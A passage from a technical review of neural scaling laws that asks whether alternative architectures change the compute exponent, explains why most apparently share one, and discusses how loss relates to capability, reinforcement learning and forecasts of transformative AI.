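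The models were also small, and in one comparison with identical training setups, the energy-based model's loss was about 0.06 higher than the transformer's. Gladstone and colleagues still expected a significant advantage at the scale of leading models, which they put at 1,000 times the data and 1,000 times the model size. A slight difference in slope is weak support for extrapolating that far.

No other group seems to have published a compute-matched test of their design. The closest work is *OpenEBFM*, in which Pu, Lu and colleagues (2026) test a different energy-based model. Their model adjusts an internal state to lower the energy, then predicts the next token from that state. They trained it at three sizes, up to about a billion parameters and 10 billion tokens, and its error fell faster than an ordinary transformer's as either size or data grew. On two collections of web text, it needed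 1.0 and 1.6 billion fewer tokens to match the transformer's final result.

This supports the claim that energy-based models learn more from each token, but not necessarily that they learn more from the same amount of compute. During training, the network processes an internal state for every token alongside the text, and it takes an extra step to adjust those states. If each token took twice as much compute, halving the number of tokens would leave the total unchanged. Pu and colleagues show curves at equal compute, but only for their own model, so we can't tell from them whether it beats a transformer trained with the same compute.

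### Built-in symmetry

A clear case of architecture changing the exponent comes from outside language. Ngo and Ravanbakhsh (2025), in *Scaling Laws and Symmetry, Evidence from Neural Force Fields*, trained networks to predict a molecule's energy and the force on each of its atoms, which chemists otherwise get from slow quantum calculations. The problem has an exact symmetry, because rotating the molecule leaves its energy unchanged and rotates the forces with it.

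An ordinary network has to learn symmetry from examples, but an architecture can also guarantee it. Ngo and Ravanbakhsh compared a plain network with three that build in symmetry in increasingly elaborate ways, using 34 million molecular structures. They measured the number of operations each architecture needs instead of estimating it with one formula for all four, and they assumed that the loss has a floor of zero.

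| Architecture | How it handles symmetry | Exponent on compute |
|---|---|---|
| MPNN | Not built in | 0.142 |
| MC-EGNN | Tracks vectors that rotate with the molecule | 0.173 |
| GemNet-OC | Uses distances and angles, which rotation leaves unchanged | 0.255 |
| eSEN | Tracks more complex geometric quantities | 0.403 |

Halving the error takes about 130 times the compute with the plain network and less than six times with eSEN. By the gain formula, eSEN's advantage grows more than fourfold with each tenfold increase in the plain network's compute, far faster than the transformer's advantage over the LSTM grew.

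The result passes several of the usual checks. The 95% intervals for the plain network and eSEN are far apart, and a second fitting method gave similar exponents and a floor close to zero for all four architectures. The slopes also improved in the same general way when Ngo and Ravanbakhsh measured compute in hours of processor time, which matters because the symmetric networks use hardware less efficiently. They tuned the training settings of the other three networks themselves but took eSEN's from earlier papers, so uneven tuning probably didn't favour eSEN.

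They also tried teaching the plain network symmetry without changing its architecture, either by penalising it for breaking the symmetry or by training it on rotated copies of the molecules. Both methods left its exponent on compute about the same, so at least in these experiments, the benefit came from the architecture itself. The main limitation is scale, since every model had to fit in the memory of a single processor.

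Ngo and Ravanbakhsh showed that an architecture can change the exponent greatly when it matches an exact structure in the problem. Ordinary language has no known symmetry this precise. The closest case Wang cites is an experiment with artificial languages built from nested parts. In that experiment, convolutional networks, whose layers combine neighbouring pieces in a similar way, improved faster than transformers. It is uncertain whether real text has a structure that transformers miss and that another architecture could exploit as much.

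### The comparisons side by side

The gains in this table are compute-equivalent gains unless it says otherwise, and a gain below 1 means that the new design did worse.

| New design and baseline | Range | Does the gain grow with compute? | Size of the gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer over LSTM | About 10^16 to 2 × 10^17 operations | Yes, with exponents of 0.093 and 0.067 | 7.9 to 29 |
| xLSTM over transformer | 2.8 × 10^18 to 8.5 × 10^22 operations | No, and it may shrink | Lower loss at every budget |
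| Olmo Hybrid over transformer | Projected from fitted curves | No clear difference in exponents | 1.3 to 1.9, in tokens |
| Six hybrids over transformer | 15 to 477 million parameters | No visible difference in loss | About 1 at equal size and data, more at equal compute |
| Looped over ordinary transformer | 25 million to 1.6 billion parameters | No | Below 1 |
| Looped over unlooped mixture of experts, fewer parameters | 5 × 10^16 to 10^18 operations | Unclear | Below 1 |
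| SMELT over unlooped mixture of experts, equal parameters | 1.3 × 10^19 to 2.2 × 10^21 operations | Slightly, with exponents of 0.250 and 0.237 | 1.07 to 1.22 |
| Mixture of experts over ordinary transformer | Varies by study | Disputed | About 2 to 20 |
| Energy-Based Transformer over transformer | Small models | Slightly, in its developers' tests | Not established |
| eSEN over plain network, for molecules | 34 million structures | Yes, with exponents of 0.403 and 0.142 | Grows more than fourfold per tenfold increase in compute |

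## Why might different architectures share the same exponent?

Most alternatives to the transformer lower the loss curve without making it clearly steeper, as several theories predict. The older theories trace the exponent to the data, which is the same for every architecture. A newer one derives it from mechanisms that nearly all large language models share. But on some problems, one architecture provably improves faster than another.

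### A long tail of rare skills

Suppose that predicting text takes a huge number of separate skills, such as recalling a particular fact or adding two numbers, and that a few come up constantly while most are rare. Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, assume that a model either has a skill or lacks it, and that it learns the most common skills first. The k-th most common skill matters for a share of predictions proportional to k^(-(α+1)), and lacking it adds the same amount to the loss on each of those predictions. A model with the first n skills then has a reducible loss proportional to the combined frequency of all the others:

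Σ k^(-(α+1)) over all k > n ≈ ∫ k^(-(α+1)) dk from n to ∞ = n^(-α)/α

The loss is therefore a power law in n, the number of skills learned. If every skill takes up the same number of parameters, n is proportional to model size, and the exponent on model size is α. If learning a skill takes a fixed number of examples of it, learning n skills takes an amount of text proportional to n^(α+1), because the n-th skill appears with a frequency proportional to 1/n^(α+1). The exponent on data is then α/(α+1). A developer who keeps model size and data in balance needs compute proportional to their product, n · n^(α+1), so the exponent on compute is α/(α+2).

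Architecture affects only how many parameters each skill takes. An architecture that stores every skill in half as many parameters performs as well at any size as another with twice the parameters. Its curve is lower but has the same slope, because the exponent α is a property of the text.

Michaud and colleagues tested the mechanism on an artificial task of 500 small puzzles whose frequencies followed a power law. Small networks learned each puzzle abruptly, roughly in order of frequency, while the average loss fell smoothly. On real language, the Pythia models' loss on most tokens improved at several scales instead of in one jump, which fits the mechanism only if most tokens depend on several skills.

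The measured exponents don't fit the predicted relation well either. In the refitted Chinchilla runs, the exponent on model size is α = 0.348, so the exponent on data should be α/(α+1) = 0.258, but the measured value is 0.366. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) also reports that the theory usually underestimates the exponent on data. *Learning Curve Theory* (Hutter, 2021) had derived the same α/(α+1) from an even simpler model, which Hutter called totally unrealistic as a picture of deep learning. He didn't know whether the relation held outside that model.

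*Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) builds on the theory with a formula in which model size and data both limit the number of skills a model learns. This could explain why Videau and colleagues found that extra text helps larger models more.

In this account, slopes can differ if one architecture needs disproportionately more compute to learn rare skills. In the calculation that Wang generalises, the number of skills learned grows as compute to the power ρ, and the exponent on compute is ρα. The text determines α, but ρ can depend on the architecture. Wang also shows that ρ may not determine the slope if a model skips some common skills and learns rarer ones. In one of his examples, the same ρ is compatible with any exponent from 0.15 to 0.40.

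### The dimension of the data

Sharma and Kaplan (2020) reach a similar conclusion through geometry in *A Neural Scaling Law from the Dimension of the Data Manifold*. An image has many pixels, but real images vary in far fewer independent ways, so they lie close to a surface, called a manifold, with a smaller number of dimensions, d.

A network in effect divides this surface into regions and makes a simple approximation in each one. Halving the width of the regions requires 2^d times as many, so with N parameters the width shrinks as N^(-1/d). If the approximation within each region is linear, its error is proportional to the square of the width, and the squared error is proportional to the fourth power. The loss therefore falls as N^(-4/d), and no property of the architecture appears in the exponent.

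*Explaining Neural Scaling Laws* (Bahri, Dyer and colleagues, 2021) extended the argument to the amount of data. Networks trained to imitate other networks, where the researchers could choose d, followed the 4/d rule. The relation was less clear on standard image datasets. Changing the images or adding noise to them strongly affected the exponent, while merging the labels into broader categories had no effect, as expected if the exponent reflects how the inputs vary.

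The value of d is harder to determine for text. Kaplan and colleagues' exponent of 0.076 on model size implies about 53 dimensions, and the refitted Chinchilla exponent implies about 11, although both come from transformers trained on ordinary text. Much of that gap probably arises because Kaplan and colleagues' fit has no term for irreducible loss.

The theory also allows architecture to affect the exponent, because the relevant d is the dimension of the data as the trained network represents it. A network that ignores irrelevant variation has a smaller d. But this effect seems too weak to explain the force-field results. Rotation accounts for only three dimensions, and removing them would nearly triple the exponent only if molecules varied in about five dimensions to begin with.

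In early 2023, Villalobos judged these two papers the most convincing theoretical work on scaling. In their 2026 review, *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization*, Lavie, Levi and Kahn still treat the structure of the data as a leading explanation. But they warn that exponents aren't necessarily universal, and that the power-law form itself may be an artefact of fitting curves that are too inflexible.

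### Power laws from data that has none

The text and images in these studies contain power laws, which seemed a natural explanation for the power law in the loss. Barkeshli and colleagues tested this explanation in early 2026 by training two-layer transformers on random walks. They linked about 8,000 points at random, with an average of 13 links each, and generated sequences by moving repeatedly from a point to one of its neighbours, chosen with equal probability. Neither the network nor the walks contained a power law.

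The loss still followed a power law, with exponents of about 1.03 on model size and 0.75 on data. Counting how often each point follows another would give an exponent of 1 on data, so the transformers' loss fell more slowly with extra data than it would with counting. A power law fitted the results much better than an exponential curve, with about a seventh of the squared error for model size and a twenty-fourth for data.

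The tail of rare skills is therefore not the only possible source of a power law, but the data still affected the exponent. Barkeshli and colleagues also trained transformers on increasingly simplified text, ending with text generated only from the frequencies of token pairs. The exponent on model size changed steadily as the text became simpler, while the exponent on the amount of data stayed near 0.5.

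### Exponents fixed by the model's own mechanics

Liu and Gore (2026) go further in *Neural Scaling Universality*, arguing that the exponents for today's language models hardly depend on the data. They trace the reducible loss to three sources.

The first possible explanation is unfinished training. A language model's last step, the softmax, turns scores into probabilities. Text often leaves little doubt about the next token, so the model has to assign one token a probability close to 1. The training signal weakens as that probability approaches 1, and the loss falls only as training time to the power −1/3. Training time here is the sum of the learning rates over all steps, which is roughly proportional to the number of tokens if every model is well tuned and sees only fresh text.

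The other two sources are the model's width m, the number of values it uses to represent a token, and its number of layers ℓ. A model represents many more features than it has values, so the features interfere with one another and cause an error proportional to 1/m. Most layers make similar small corrections, and averaging their errors leaves a loss proportional to 1/ℓ. Together these give

L = L0 + c_D/D^(1/3) + c_m/m + c_ℓ/ℓ

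where L0 is the floor and D is the number of training tokens. A transformer has about 12m²ℓ parameters. For a given number of parameters N, the best shape keeps the ratio of m to ℓ constant, so both grow as N^(1/3) and the last two terms merge into one:

L = L0 + c_D/D^(1/3) + c_N/N^(1/3)

Since compute C is about 6ND and the two terms have the same exponent, the best split makes N and D both grow as C^(1/2). Each term then shrinks as (C^(1/2))^(-1/3), which is C^(-1/6).

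Liu and Gore expect mixtures of experts and looped transformers to change the coefficients, especially c_ℓ, but not the exponents. Smaller coefficients would still save compute at every scale, because in their formulas the compute needed to reach a given loss is proportional to c_D³ · c_m² · c_ℓ. Halving c_ℓ halves the compute, and halving c_D cuts it by a factor of eight.

The three accounts give these exponents, with the best split between size and data:

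| Account | Model size | Data | Compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tail of rare skills | α | α/(α+1) | α/(α+2) |
| Dimension of the data | 4/d | 4/d | 2/d |
| Liu and Gore | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/6 |

Liu and Gore checked their formula against three families of transformers. For Pythia, they followed eight models with 70 million to 12 billion parameters through training. When they fitted the exponent on time instead of fixing it, they got values between 0.31 and 0.37 for four of these models. The evidence on width and depth was weaker, because they had to estimate three unknowns from six models.

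In the Chinchilla runs, all three terms fitted well once Liu and Gore excluded the runs with too little training data, and the frontier followed C^(-1/6). Earlier estimates of that exponent, 0.155 and 0.178, lie on either side of one sixth. Results from the third family, Farseer, were also consistent with an exponent of one third for both size and data. Farseer models get wider in exact proportion to their depth, so they can't show whether width and depth have separate effects.

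These checks are encouraging but weak, because a fit with an adjustable floor can match a range of exponents. Other fits that include a floor give exponents on compute from 0.074, for Ferbach and colleagues' transformers, to about 0.24, for the unlooped mixture of experts in *SMELT*. The true exponent could still be one sixth in every case, but if fits can be that wrong, the agreement for Chinchilla would be weaker evidence too. Liu and Gore's position paper describes universality as a hypothesis that needs further verification.

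They also suggest that the data may set the exponent early in training, while the model still spreads its probability over many tokens, and that the fixed exponents apply later. If so, very small experiments could find differences in slope that disappear at scale. The comparison of LSTMs and transformers on text stopped at a loss of 4.4, where models are still very unsure of the next token, so the difference in slope it found may be specific to the early stage.

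### Measurements of a shared exponent

The best-known evidence for parallel curves predates all of these theories. Hestness and colleagues trained LSTMs and recurrent highway networks to predict words. The two architectures have noticeably different internal structures, but for both, the loss fell as the amount of data grew, with an exponent within 1% of 0.0656. Two speech recognisers, one of which used attention, had exponents within 0.7% of 0.299.

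However, all these networks were at least partly recurrent, and both speech recognisers contained several LSTM layers. The designs compared differ from one another much less than LSTMs differ from transformers.

The exponents are also for data, and models that share an exponent on data may not share one on compute. In the word experiments, the best model size grew as the 0.69 power of the data for two-layer LSTMs and the 0.78 power for four-layer ones. If every model passed over its data equally often, compute grew as the 1.69 and 1.78 powers of the data. Dividing the shared data exponent, 0.0656, by these powers gives exponents on compute of 0.039 and 0.037. That difference of about 5% is as large as the one between looped and unlooped models in *SMELT*, but it would not appear on a plot of loss against data.

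*Data Scaling Laws in NMT* (Bansal, Ghorbani and colleagues, 2022) compared a more varied set of models on English-to-German translation. The three models were a standard transformer with separate parts for reading and writing, a single-part transformer like those in the GPT series, and a hybrid with a transformer for reading and an LSTM for writing. Each had about 300 million parameters and trained on up to 512 million sentence pairs. A single exponent of 0.285 described all three well. The fitted coefficients imply that the hybrid needed about 8% more data than the standard transformer to reach the same loss when data was the bottleneck.

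Changing the data could have a larger effect. When Bansal and colleagues replaced the human-written English sentences with machine translations of the German ones, the exponent fell from about 0.28 to 0.19. Filtering the data or adding random errors left the exponent almost unchanged, whereas adding noise to images did change it in Bahri and colleagues' experiments.

This fits the idea that the exponent is a property of the data, but the test of architecture is incomplete. Bansal and colleagues fitted one exponent to all three models and found that it worked. They didn't report how much the exponents might have differed if each model had been fitted separately, and they say they don't know whether the result holds for very different architectures.

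### Problems where architecture changes the exponent

In *Scaling Laws and Representation Learning in Simple Hierarchical Languages* (2025), Cagnetta, Favero and colleagues invented languages whose exponents they could calculate in advance. Each sentence grows from one hidden symbol. A randomly chosen rule expands it into two symbols, each of these expands in the same way, and after four rounds there are 16 tokens. The network has to predict the last token from the other 15. To do this well, it must work out the hidden symbols from correlations between tokens, which are weaker for more distant parts of the sentence.

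If each symbol has m possible rules, learning each further level of the hierarchy takes m² times as much data for a transformer and m times as much for a convolutional network. Each level reduces the reducible loss by the same factor for both, so the convolutional network's exponent is twice the transformer's. For one language, with 16 symbols and four rules per symbol, the theory gives exponents of 1 for the convolutional network and 0.5 for the transformer, and the measured curves agreed. With these exponents, a reduction in reducible loss that takes the convolutional network 1,000 times as much data takes the transformer a million times as much.

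The convolutional network's advantage comes from using the same weights at every position. Once it has learned the rules in one part of the sentence, it can apply them everywhere. Cagnetta and colleagues also trained a network with the same local connections but separate weights at each position. It matched the convolutional network for two levels, then fell back to the transformer's slope. Changing the transformer's optimiser shifted its curve without changing the slope.

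Real language is less regular than the data these rules generate. The convolutional network had one layer for each level of the hierarchy and grouped the tokens exactly as the rules did, which nobody could arrange for ordinary text. Cagnetta and colleagues suggest that attention might do better on sentences with varying structures. Their transformers also lacked the feed-forward layers that standard transformers have, and the exponents describe scaling with data rather than compute.

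Feature learning, in which training changes the patterns a network detects and not just how it combines them, is a second route to a steeper curve. *A Dynamical Model of Neural Scaling Laws* (2024) found that the compute exponents of networks that learn features differed substantially from those predicted for networks with fixed features. A follow-up by the same team, *How Feature Learning Can Improve Neural Scaling Laws* (Bordelon, Atanasov and Pehlevan, 2024), worked out when this should happen.

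Suppose the exponent on training time is s when a network's features stay as they were at the start. If s is above 1, the target is easy for those features, and learning better ones lowers the loss without changing the exponent. If s is below 1, the target is hard, and learning better features raises the exponent to 2s/(1+s), so 0.5 becomes 0.67 and 0.1 becomes 0.18. The exponent on compute rises less, for example from 0.067 to 0.095 for one standard type of network with s = 0.1.

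The prediction worked well for networks trained on a million images of handwritten digits. On small colour photographs, the networks followed it at first and then improved faster than predicted. But the theory assumes squared error and plain gradient descent, while language models use cross-entropy and more elaborate optimisers.

Transformers and LSTMs both already learn features, so feature learning doesn't automatically favor either. But s depends on the architecture as well as the target. Bordelon and colleagues changed the exponent for a fixed target just by changing the activation function, the non-linear step between layers. Their theory also predicts that if one architecture beats another with fixed features, it will still win when both learn features. This might make it possible to screen new designs with little compute, but they say the prediction needs much more testing.

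### Why most claimed differences are probably wrong

If architectures normally share an exponent, a claimed difference is likely to be an error even when the comparison is fairly good. Suppose that one new architecture in 20 really has a different exponent, and that a typical comparison detects a real difference 80% of the time. When the exponents are the same, suppose it still finds a difference 20% of the time because of uneven tuning, a wrong floor or noise. About 83% of reported differences would then be false. The assumed rates are invented, but the false-alarm rate doesn't seem too high given how much fitted exponents vary.

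If 50 of 1,000 new architectures had a different exponent, and comparisons detected 40 of them but also reported false differences for 190 of the other 950, only about 17% of the reported differences would be real. If better methods, such as testing whether separate exponents predict larger runs better than a shared one, cut the false-positive rate from 20% to 2% and still detected those 40, the share would rise to 68%.

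Replication helps less than better methods in this example. A second comparison of the same quality that also finds a difference raises the probability from 17% to 46%, but only if its errors are independent of the first one's. The errors are not independent if both groups tune the new architecture carefully and neglect the baseline.

The guess of one in 20 could easily be too low. The evidence for shared exponents comes mostly from related architectures and from curves plotted against the amount of data, and some of it depends on assuming a shared exponent. The theories that predict a shared exponent also give different explanations for it.

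The starting probability should also depend on the design. A change that mainly reduces the compute needed per parameter is likely to lower the coefficient. The exponent is more likely to change when the new architecture removes a bottleneck, as transformers did with the LSTM's fixed-size memory, or builds in a structure that the old one has to learn, as the force-field networks did with rotational symmetry.

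A specific explanation of this kind also makes a claim easier to test. If shared weights cause the steeper slope, the slope should become shallower when the weights are no longer shared, as it did in Cagnetta and colleagues' experiment. Wang proposes a harder test, which uses measurements of what two architectures have learned to predict which will improve faster on each of two tasks. If the prediction is that a different architecture will improve faster on each task, a fitting error would be unlikely to produce that result.

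A confirmed change of exponent would be more informative to a forecaster than another constant gain of the same size. Developers find constant gains regularly, so any forecast based on past progress already includes a steady supply of them but very few changes of exponent.

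## Does lower loss at the same compute mean more capability?

A steeper loss curve is a warning only if lower loss makes models more capable. Within one family of models it usually does, on average. But many tasks don't follow the trend, and two architectures with the same loss can differ in what they can do. Developers also train models further after the text-prediction stage, and the loss curve doesn't show how much capability that adds.

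### From compute to a test score

Forecasters often predict a test score in two steps. They extend the scaling curve to get the loss at a larger compute budget, then use existing models to estimate the score at that loss. *Extrapolating GPT-N performance* is an early example. It uses models from the GPT-3 series, which were all trained on 300 billion tokens regardless of size, so plotting scores against size would not have shown the best score for a given amount of compute. The forecast therefore relates scores to loss and takes the loss at larger budgets from Kaplan and colleagues' scaling laws.

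The direct method leaves out loss altogether. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, ran 130 experiments on transformers with up to 17 billion parameters and fitted accuracy Q to training compute C:

−log Q = A/C^α

A and α differ between benchmarks. For multiple-choice tests, Q is first rescaled so that guessing scores zero. The formula gives an S-shaped curve. With an invented exponent of 0.2, ten times the compute raises a score from 5% to 15%, from 50% to 65%, or from 95% to 97%. The same compute-equivalent gain can therefore look large or trivial depending on how hard the test is.

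Krajewski and colleagues fitted both methods to runs of up to 6 × 10^21 operations and predicted the scores of larger ones. The direct method's average error was about 2%, against 6.4% and 6.7% for two versions of the two-step method. They attribute the gap to compounding, since the second step adds its own error to any error in the predicted loss. But the two-step formulas also fitted the smaller runs less well on average, so the choice of formula may explain part of the gap. In another test in the same paper, the direct method's error was 4.7% overall, ranging from 0.6% on a set of science questions to 13.4% on a set of programming problems.

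The direct method is less convenient for comparing architectures. A and α may depend on the training recipe, and Krajewski and colleagues tested only standard transformers. A new architecture would need its own training runs, large enough for the models to score clearly above chance. With the two-step method, a forecaster could measure the new architecture's loss in small runs and reuse the second step from transformers, but only if models with equal loss have equal ability across the two architectures.

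### Tasks that don't follow the trend

*Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found that scores improved smoothly and predictably as loss fell on only 18 (39%). On some of the others, scores got worse, or rose and then fell. On some, scores showed no trend or were too noisy to reveal one, and on a few they stayed flat before improving suddenly.

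In 2022, Wei and colleagues described tasks on which models scored near chance until they reached a certain size, and called these abilities emergent. In 2023, however, Schaeffer and colleagues argued that such jumps can come from the way a test is scored. Suppose an answer has ten tokens and only a perfect answer counts. As the chance of getting each token right rises from 50% to 80% to 95%, the chance of a perfect answer rises from 0.1% to 11% to 60%. A test that gave credit for each correct token would show steady progress.

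Lourie and colleagues summarize later work as showing that a different metric removes some of the jumps but not all. A smoother metric helps forecasters because it can show progress before the jump. But if a job is only worth paying for when every step is right, the economic effect will still be sudden.

The text used to measure loss can also change the result. Lourie and colleagues compared models trained on two web collections, C4 and RedPajama, using a test of conversational question answering. The RedPajama models seemed to do better on the test at a given loss on C4, but the C4 models seemed to do better at a given loss on computer code. These models differed in training data, but the same thing could happen with two architectures if one is relatively better at code and the other at prose.

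It is unclear how far these results conflict with the smooth curves found by Krajewski and colleagues, who fitted only runs that scored at least five points above chance and say that extrapolation becomes reliable only beyond a threshold that depends on the task. Lourie and colleagues describe a task that looked trendless in one study because the models covered too narrow a range of loss. Some of the 28 irregular tasks might therefore become regular in larger models. Until then, a forecaster interested in one ability can't assume that it will follow the average.

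### Does equal loss mean equal ability?

The best evidence that it does comes from *LLMs on the Line*, in which Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025) studied more than 6,000 checkpoints, which are copies of models saved during training. They looked at how a model's loss on ordinary text relates to its loss on the correct answers to test questions, and found that a power law with two floors fits well:

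L_test = K(L_text − E_text)^κ + E_test

This curve moved a lot when the training data changed, but barely moved when the architecture changed from Llama, a transformer, to Mamba, a recurrent model. The table compares models with about 420 million parameters after about 8 billion tokens of training.

| Training data | Loss on text, Mamba | Loss on text, Llama | Loss on test answers, Mamba | Loss on test answers, Llama |
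|---|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu | 3.63 | 3.58 | 3.88 | 4.04 |
| The Pile, uncopyrighted part | 3.41 | 3.41 | 4.70 | 4.68 |
| C4 | 3.61 | 3.58 | 4.75 | 4.78 |

Changing the data shifts the test loss by up to 0.87, compared with at most 0.16 for changing the architecture. Mayilvahanan and colleagues conclude that developers can choose an architecture for its training efficiency without worrying about how the choice affects test performance. If they are right, a forecaster can use results from transformers for the second step, from loss to capability.

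However, their tests were short questions, and a low loss on the right answer doesn't mean that a model would choose it. On one set of hard science questions, Mamba never did better than chance, although its loss followed the curve closely. They tried context lengths only up to 3,076 tokens, and none of the tests required a model to find a detail in a long document, where a recurrent model's compressed memory would probably fall short. Mayilvahanan and colleagues also mention an exception found by Saunshi and colleagues, who made models deeper during training and got a markedly different relation between loss and accuracy.

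Looped transformers may be another exception. *SMELT* used 96 results from its unlooped models to fit a curve that predicts test score from loss. Its looped models scored higher than the curve predicted, by an average of 0.9 points on DCLM Core, a set of 22 language tests, and 1.3 points on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions. The gap on DCLM Core grew from 0.5 points in the smallest models to 1.2 in the largest.

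These are small differences on noisy tests. When the same researchers varied how many layers to loop, a model with six looped layers had a loss of 1.852 and scored 29.7 on DCLM Core, while one with eight had a loss of 1.854 and scored 31.8. They trained each model only once, so a two-point gap at almost the same loss could easily be luck. The 96 looped results also come from only 16 training runs, six from each. Still, the average excess was positive at every model size on both tests, and it agrees with the earlier experiment in which a looped model had a higher loss than an ordinary one but solved more mathematical word problems. The effect is probably real, in which case a loss curve slightly understates what looped models can do.

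### What an average over text can hide

Suppose that 1% of the tokens in a text can only be predicted by looking up a detail, such as a name or a number, from many pages earlier. One model gives the right token a probability of 90% in these cases, and another gives it 10%. This adds only 0.022 to the second model's average loss. The second model can make up the difference by giving the right token about 2% more probability, in relative terms, everywhere else. The two models then have the same loss, but only one can reliably look things up.

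Average loss gives little weight to long contexts, because most documents are short and so few tokens have thousands of others before them. But a model needs to use long contexts to work through a large codebase or a long legal case. Qiao and colleagues' hybrids, for example, had overlapping loss curves but differed early in training in how well they used long contexts.

SMELT's advantage was also uneven. At 10^21 operations, in models of medium sparsity, looping saved an estimated 20.4% of the compute on code and 14.8% on web pages. The improvement in loss was about 1.5 times as large on documents of more than 256 tokens as on shorter ones. Adding parameters or experts to the unlooped model produced no such difference between long and short documents, so the difference seems to come from the looped design and not from better models in general.

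Looping also helped more when the prompt contained worked examples. Across 16 tasks, the looped models led by 0.9 points without examples and by 1.9 points with at least one. A forecaster comparing two architectures should therefore plot separate curves for code, long documents and tasks that require lookup. A new architecture could be much better at one of these without a noticeably steeper overall curve.

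### Reinforcement learning and longer answers

The loss curve describes pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text. Developers then use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems and training makes its successful answers more likely. This can take much less compute than pretraining. For DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a reasoning model from early 2025, it took 3.75% as much, according to Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*.

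Khatri and colleagues spent more than 400,000 processor-hours measuring how success on held-out problems, mostly in mathematics, rises with reinforcement-learning compute. They fitted the curve

R(C) = R0 + (A − R0)/(1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

where R0 is the success rate at the start, A is the ceiling, C_mid is the compute that achieves half of the possible gain, and B sets how steep the curve is. With a B of about 2, as in their best recipe, a model has 90% of the possible gain at three times C_mid and 99% at ten times. Beyond that, extra compute is almost useless unless something raises the ceiling.

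The ceiling depended on the recipe. In one comparison, calculating the model's final layer with greater numerical precision raised the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61. That gain is larger than the margin of error, which three repeated runs of the best recipe suggest is 0.02. Letting the model write up to 32,000 tokens instead of 14,000 slowed its early progress but led to a higher ceiling, so the two curves crossed.

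Yet many of the choices mattered less in combination. When Khatri and colleagues removed one improvement at a time from their best recipe, this mainly affected speed, and the ceiling usually stayed about the same. Even removing the precision fix made little difference to the smaller of their two models. The ceilings also apply to a fixed model and a fixed set of problems, so they don't show that reinforcement learning in general is about to stop producing gains.

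The results of reinforcement learning also depend on the model. A larger mixture-of-experts model overtook a standard transformer with 8 billion parameters using a sixth of the transformer's reinforcement-learning compute, and had a much higher ceiling. The models differed in both size and architecture, so the comparison doesn't show how much the architecture contributed. *A Primer in Post-Training Reasoning Data* (2026) lists architecture among the factors that can change the ceiling, but a forecaster would need a comparison of two architectures with equal pretraining loss.

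Within one architecture, pretraining loss may still predict the result of reinforcement learning well. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, trained transformers with 5 million to 1 billion parameters on records of human chess games, then used reinforcement learning on chess puzzles. For a given amount of reinforcement-learning compute, pretraining loss predicted the final score well. Models pretrained on more games also improved faster. A language model with a billion parameters showed the same pattern in mathematics.

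As the total budget grew, the best share for reinforcement learning rose from 5% to 32% for a model with 20 million parameters. If this also happens in large language models, the pretraining curve will cover a shrinking share of what developers spend. Shen and colleagues also found that reinforcement learning made the larger models much more likely to solve a puzzle on the first attempt, but hardly changed the chance that at least one of 16 attempts would succeed. Much of the benefit therefore came from models doing reliably what they could already do occasionally, although on hard puzzles training sometimes brought out correct moves that had been almost absent.

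Other studies from 2026 disagree about the shape of the curve:

- *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) extended two runs beyond the range of the fit. One kept improving steadily with the logarithm of compute, while the other levelled off. Predictions held up well for mathematics but were less reliable for coding and planning.
- *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026) found that average reward didn't rise smoothly, but an Elo rating, similar to those used in chess, rose steadily with the logarithm of compute. This allowed predictions up to a hundred times beyond the fitted range.

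Shen and colleagues point out that you can't tell from a short reinforcement-learning run where performance will level off, because a curve that will flatten looks much like one that won't. This makes reinforcement-learning curves harder to use for early warning than loss curves. Models with similar pretraining compute can also have very different abilities, so *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) examines the score attainable with a given compute budget rather than the typical score.

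Capability also depends on compute at answering time, when a model can write a long chain of reasoning or make many attempts. Krajewski and colleagues found that on programming problems, the chance that at least one attempt succeeds rises faster with the number of attempts for models trained with more compute. Architecture affects how many attempts a given amount of compute allows. A recurrent model avoids the growing computation that attention requires on long texts, so it can write more than a transformer with equal training loss and the same compute for answering. But long reasoning also requires a model to refer back to its earlier steps, which may cancel the advantage.

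### Can a loss value mark the threshold?

If some level of loss corresponded to transformative AI, a forecaster could use each architecture's scaling curve to estimate the compute needed to reach that level. Human performance at predicting text once seemed a natural choice for the target. After GPT-3 appeared in 2020, one guess was that matching human performance would require halving GPT-3's loss, which needed about two million times as much compute according to the scaling laws of the time.

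That guess was badly wrong about people. In *Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-token Prediction*, Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues (2022) found that people were worse at predicting the next token of web text than GPT-2-large, a 2019 model with less than a billion parameters. People were right less often and gave less probability to the right token. Models had therefore passed the human level at this task before GPT-3 existed, while still being unable to do most human jobs. Next-token prediction rewards a great deal of knowledge about spelling, names and formatting that people never practise using in this way.

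In *Scaling transformative autoregressive models*, Barnett and Besiroglu (2023) proposed a more demanding threshold, which they call the direct approach. They argue that if experts can't distinguish a model's scientific papers from real ones, the model must be at least as competent as the scientists who write the real ones. This gives an upper bound on the compute needed for that competence, because a model could also reach it without imitating people, just as a program can play excellent Go without playing like a human.

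The argument connects to loss through the gap D between a model's loss and the entropy of the text. D is the average amount of evidence that each token gives an ideal judge about whether a person or the model wrote it. A judge who starts undecided and stops at 90% confidence needs about 0.8 × ln 9, or 1.76, units of evidence on average. If human judges need s times as many tokens as an ideal one, the number of tokens they have to read is

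k ≈ 1.76s/D

Epoch AI used this in a forecasting model. The middle of its range for k is about 21,000 tokens, several times the length of a typical scientific paper, and its median for s is 53. These values give a D of 0.0044. With the constants Epoch AI took from Hoffmann and colleagues' fit, a transformer would need roughly 5 × 10^34 operations to get that close to the floor. With the corrected fit in *Chinchilla Scaling*, it would need about 3 × 10^32, less than a hundredth as many.

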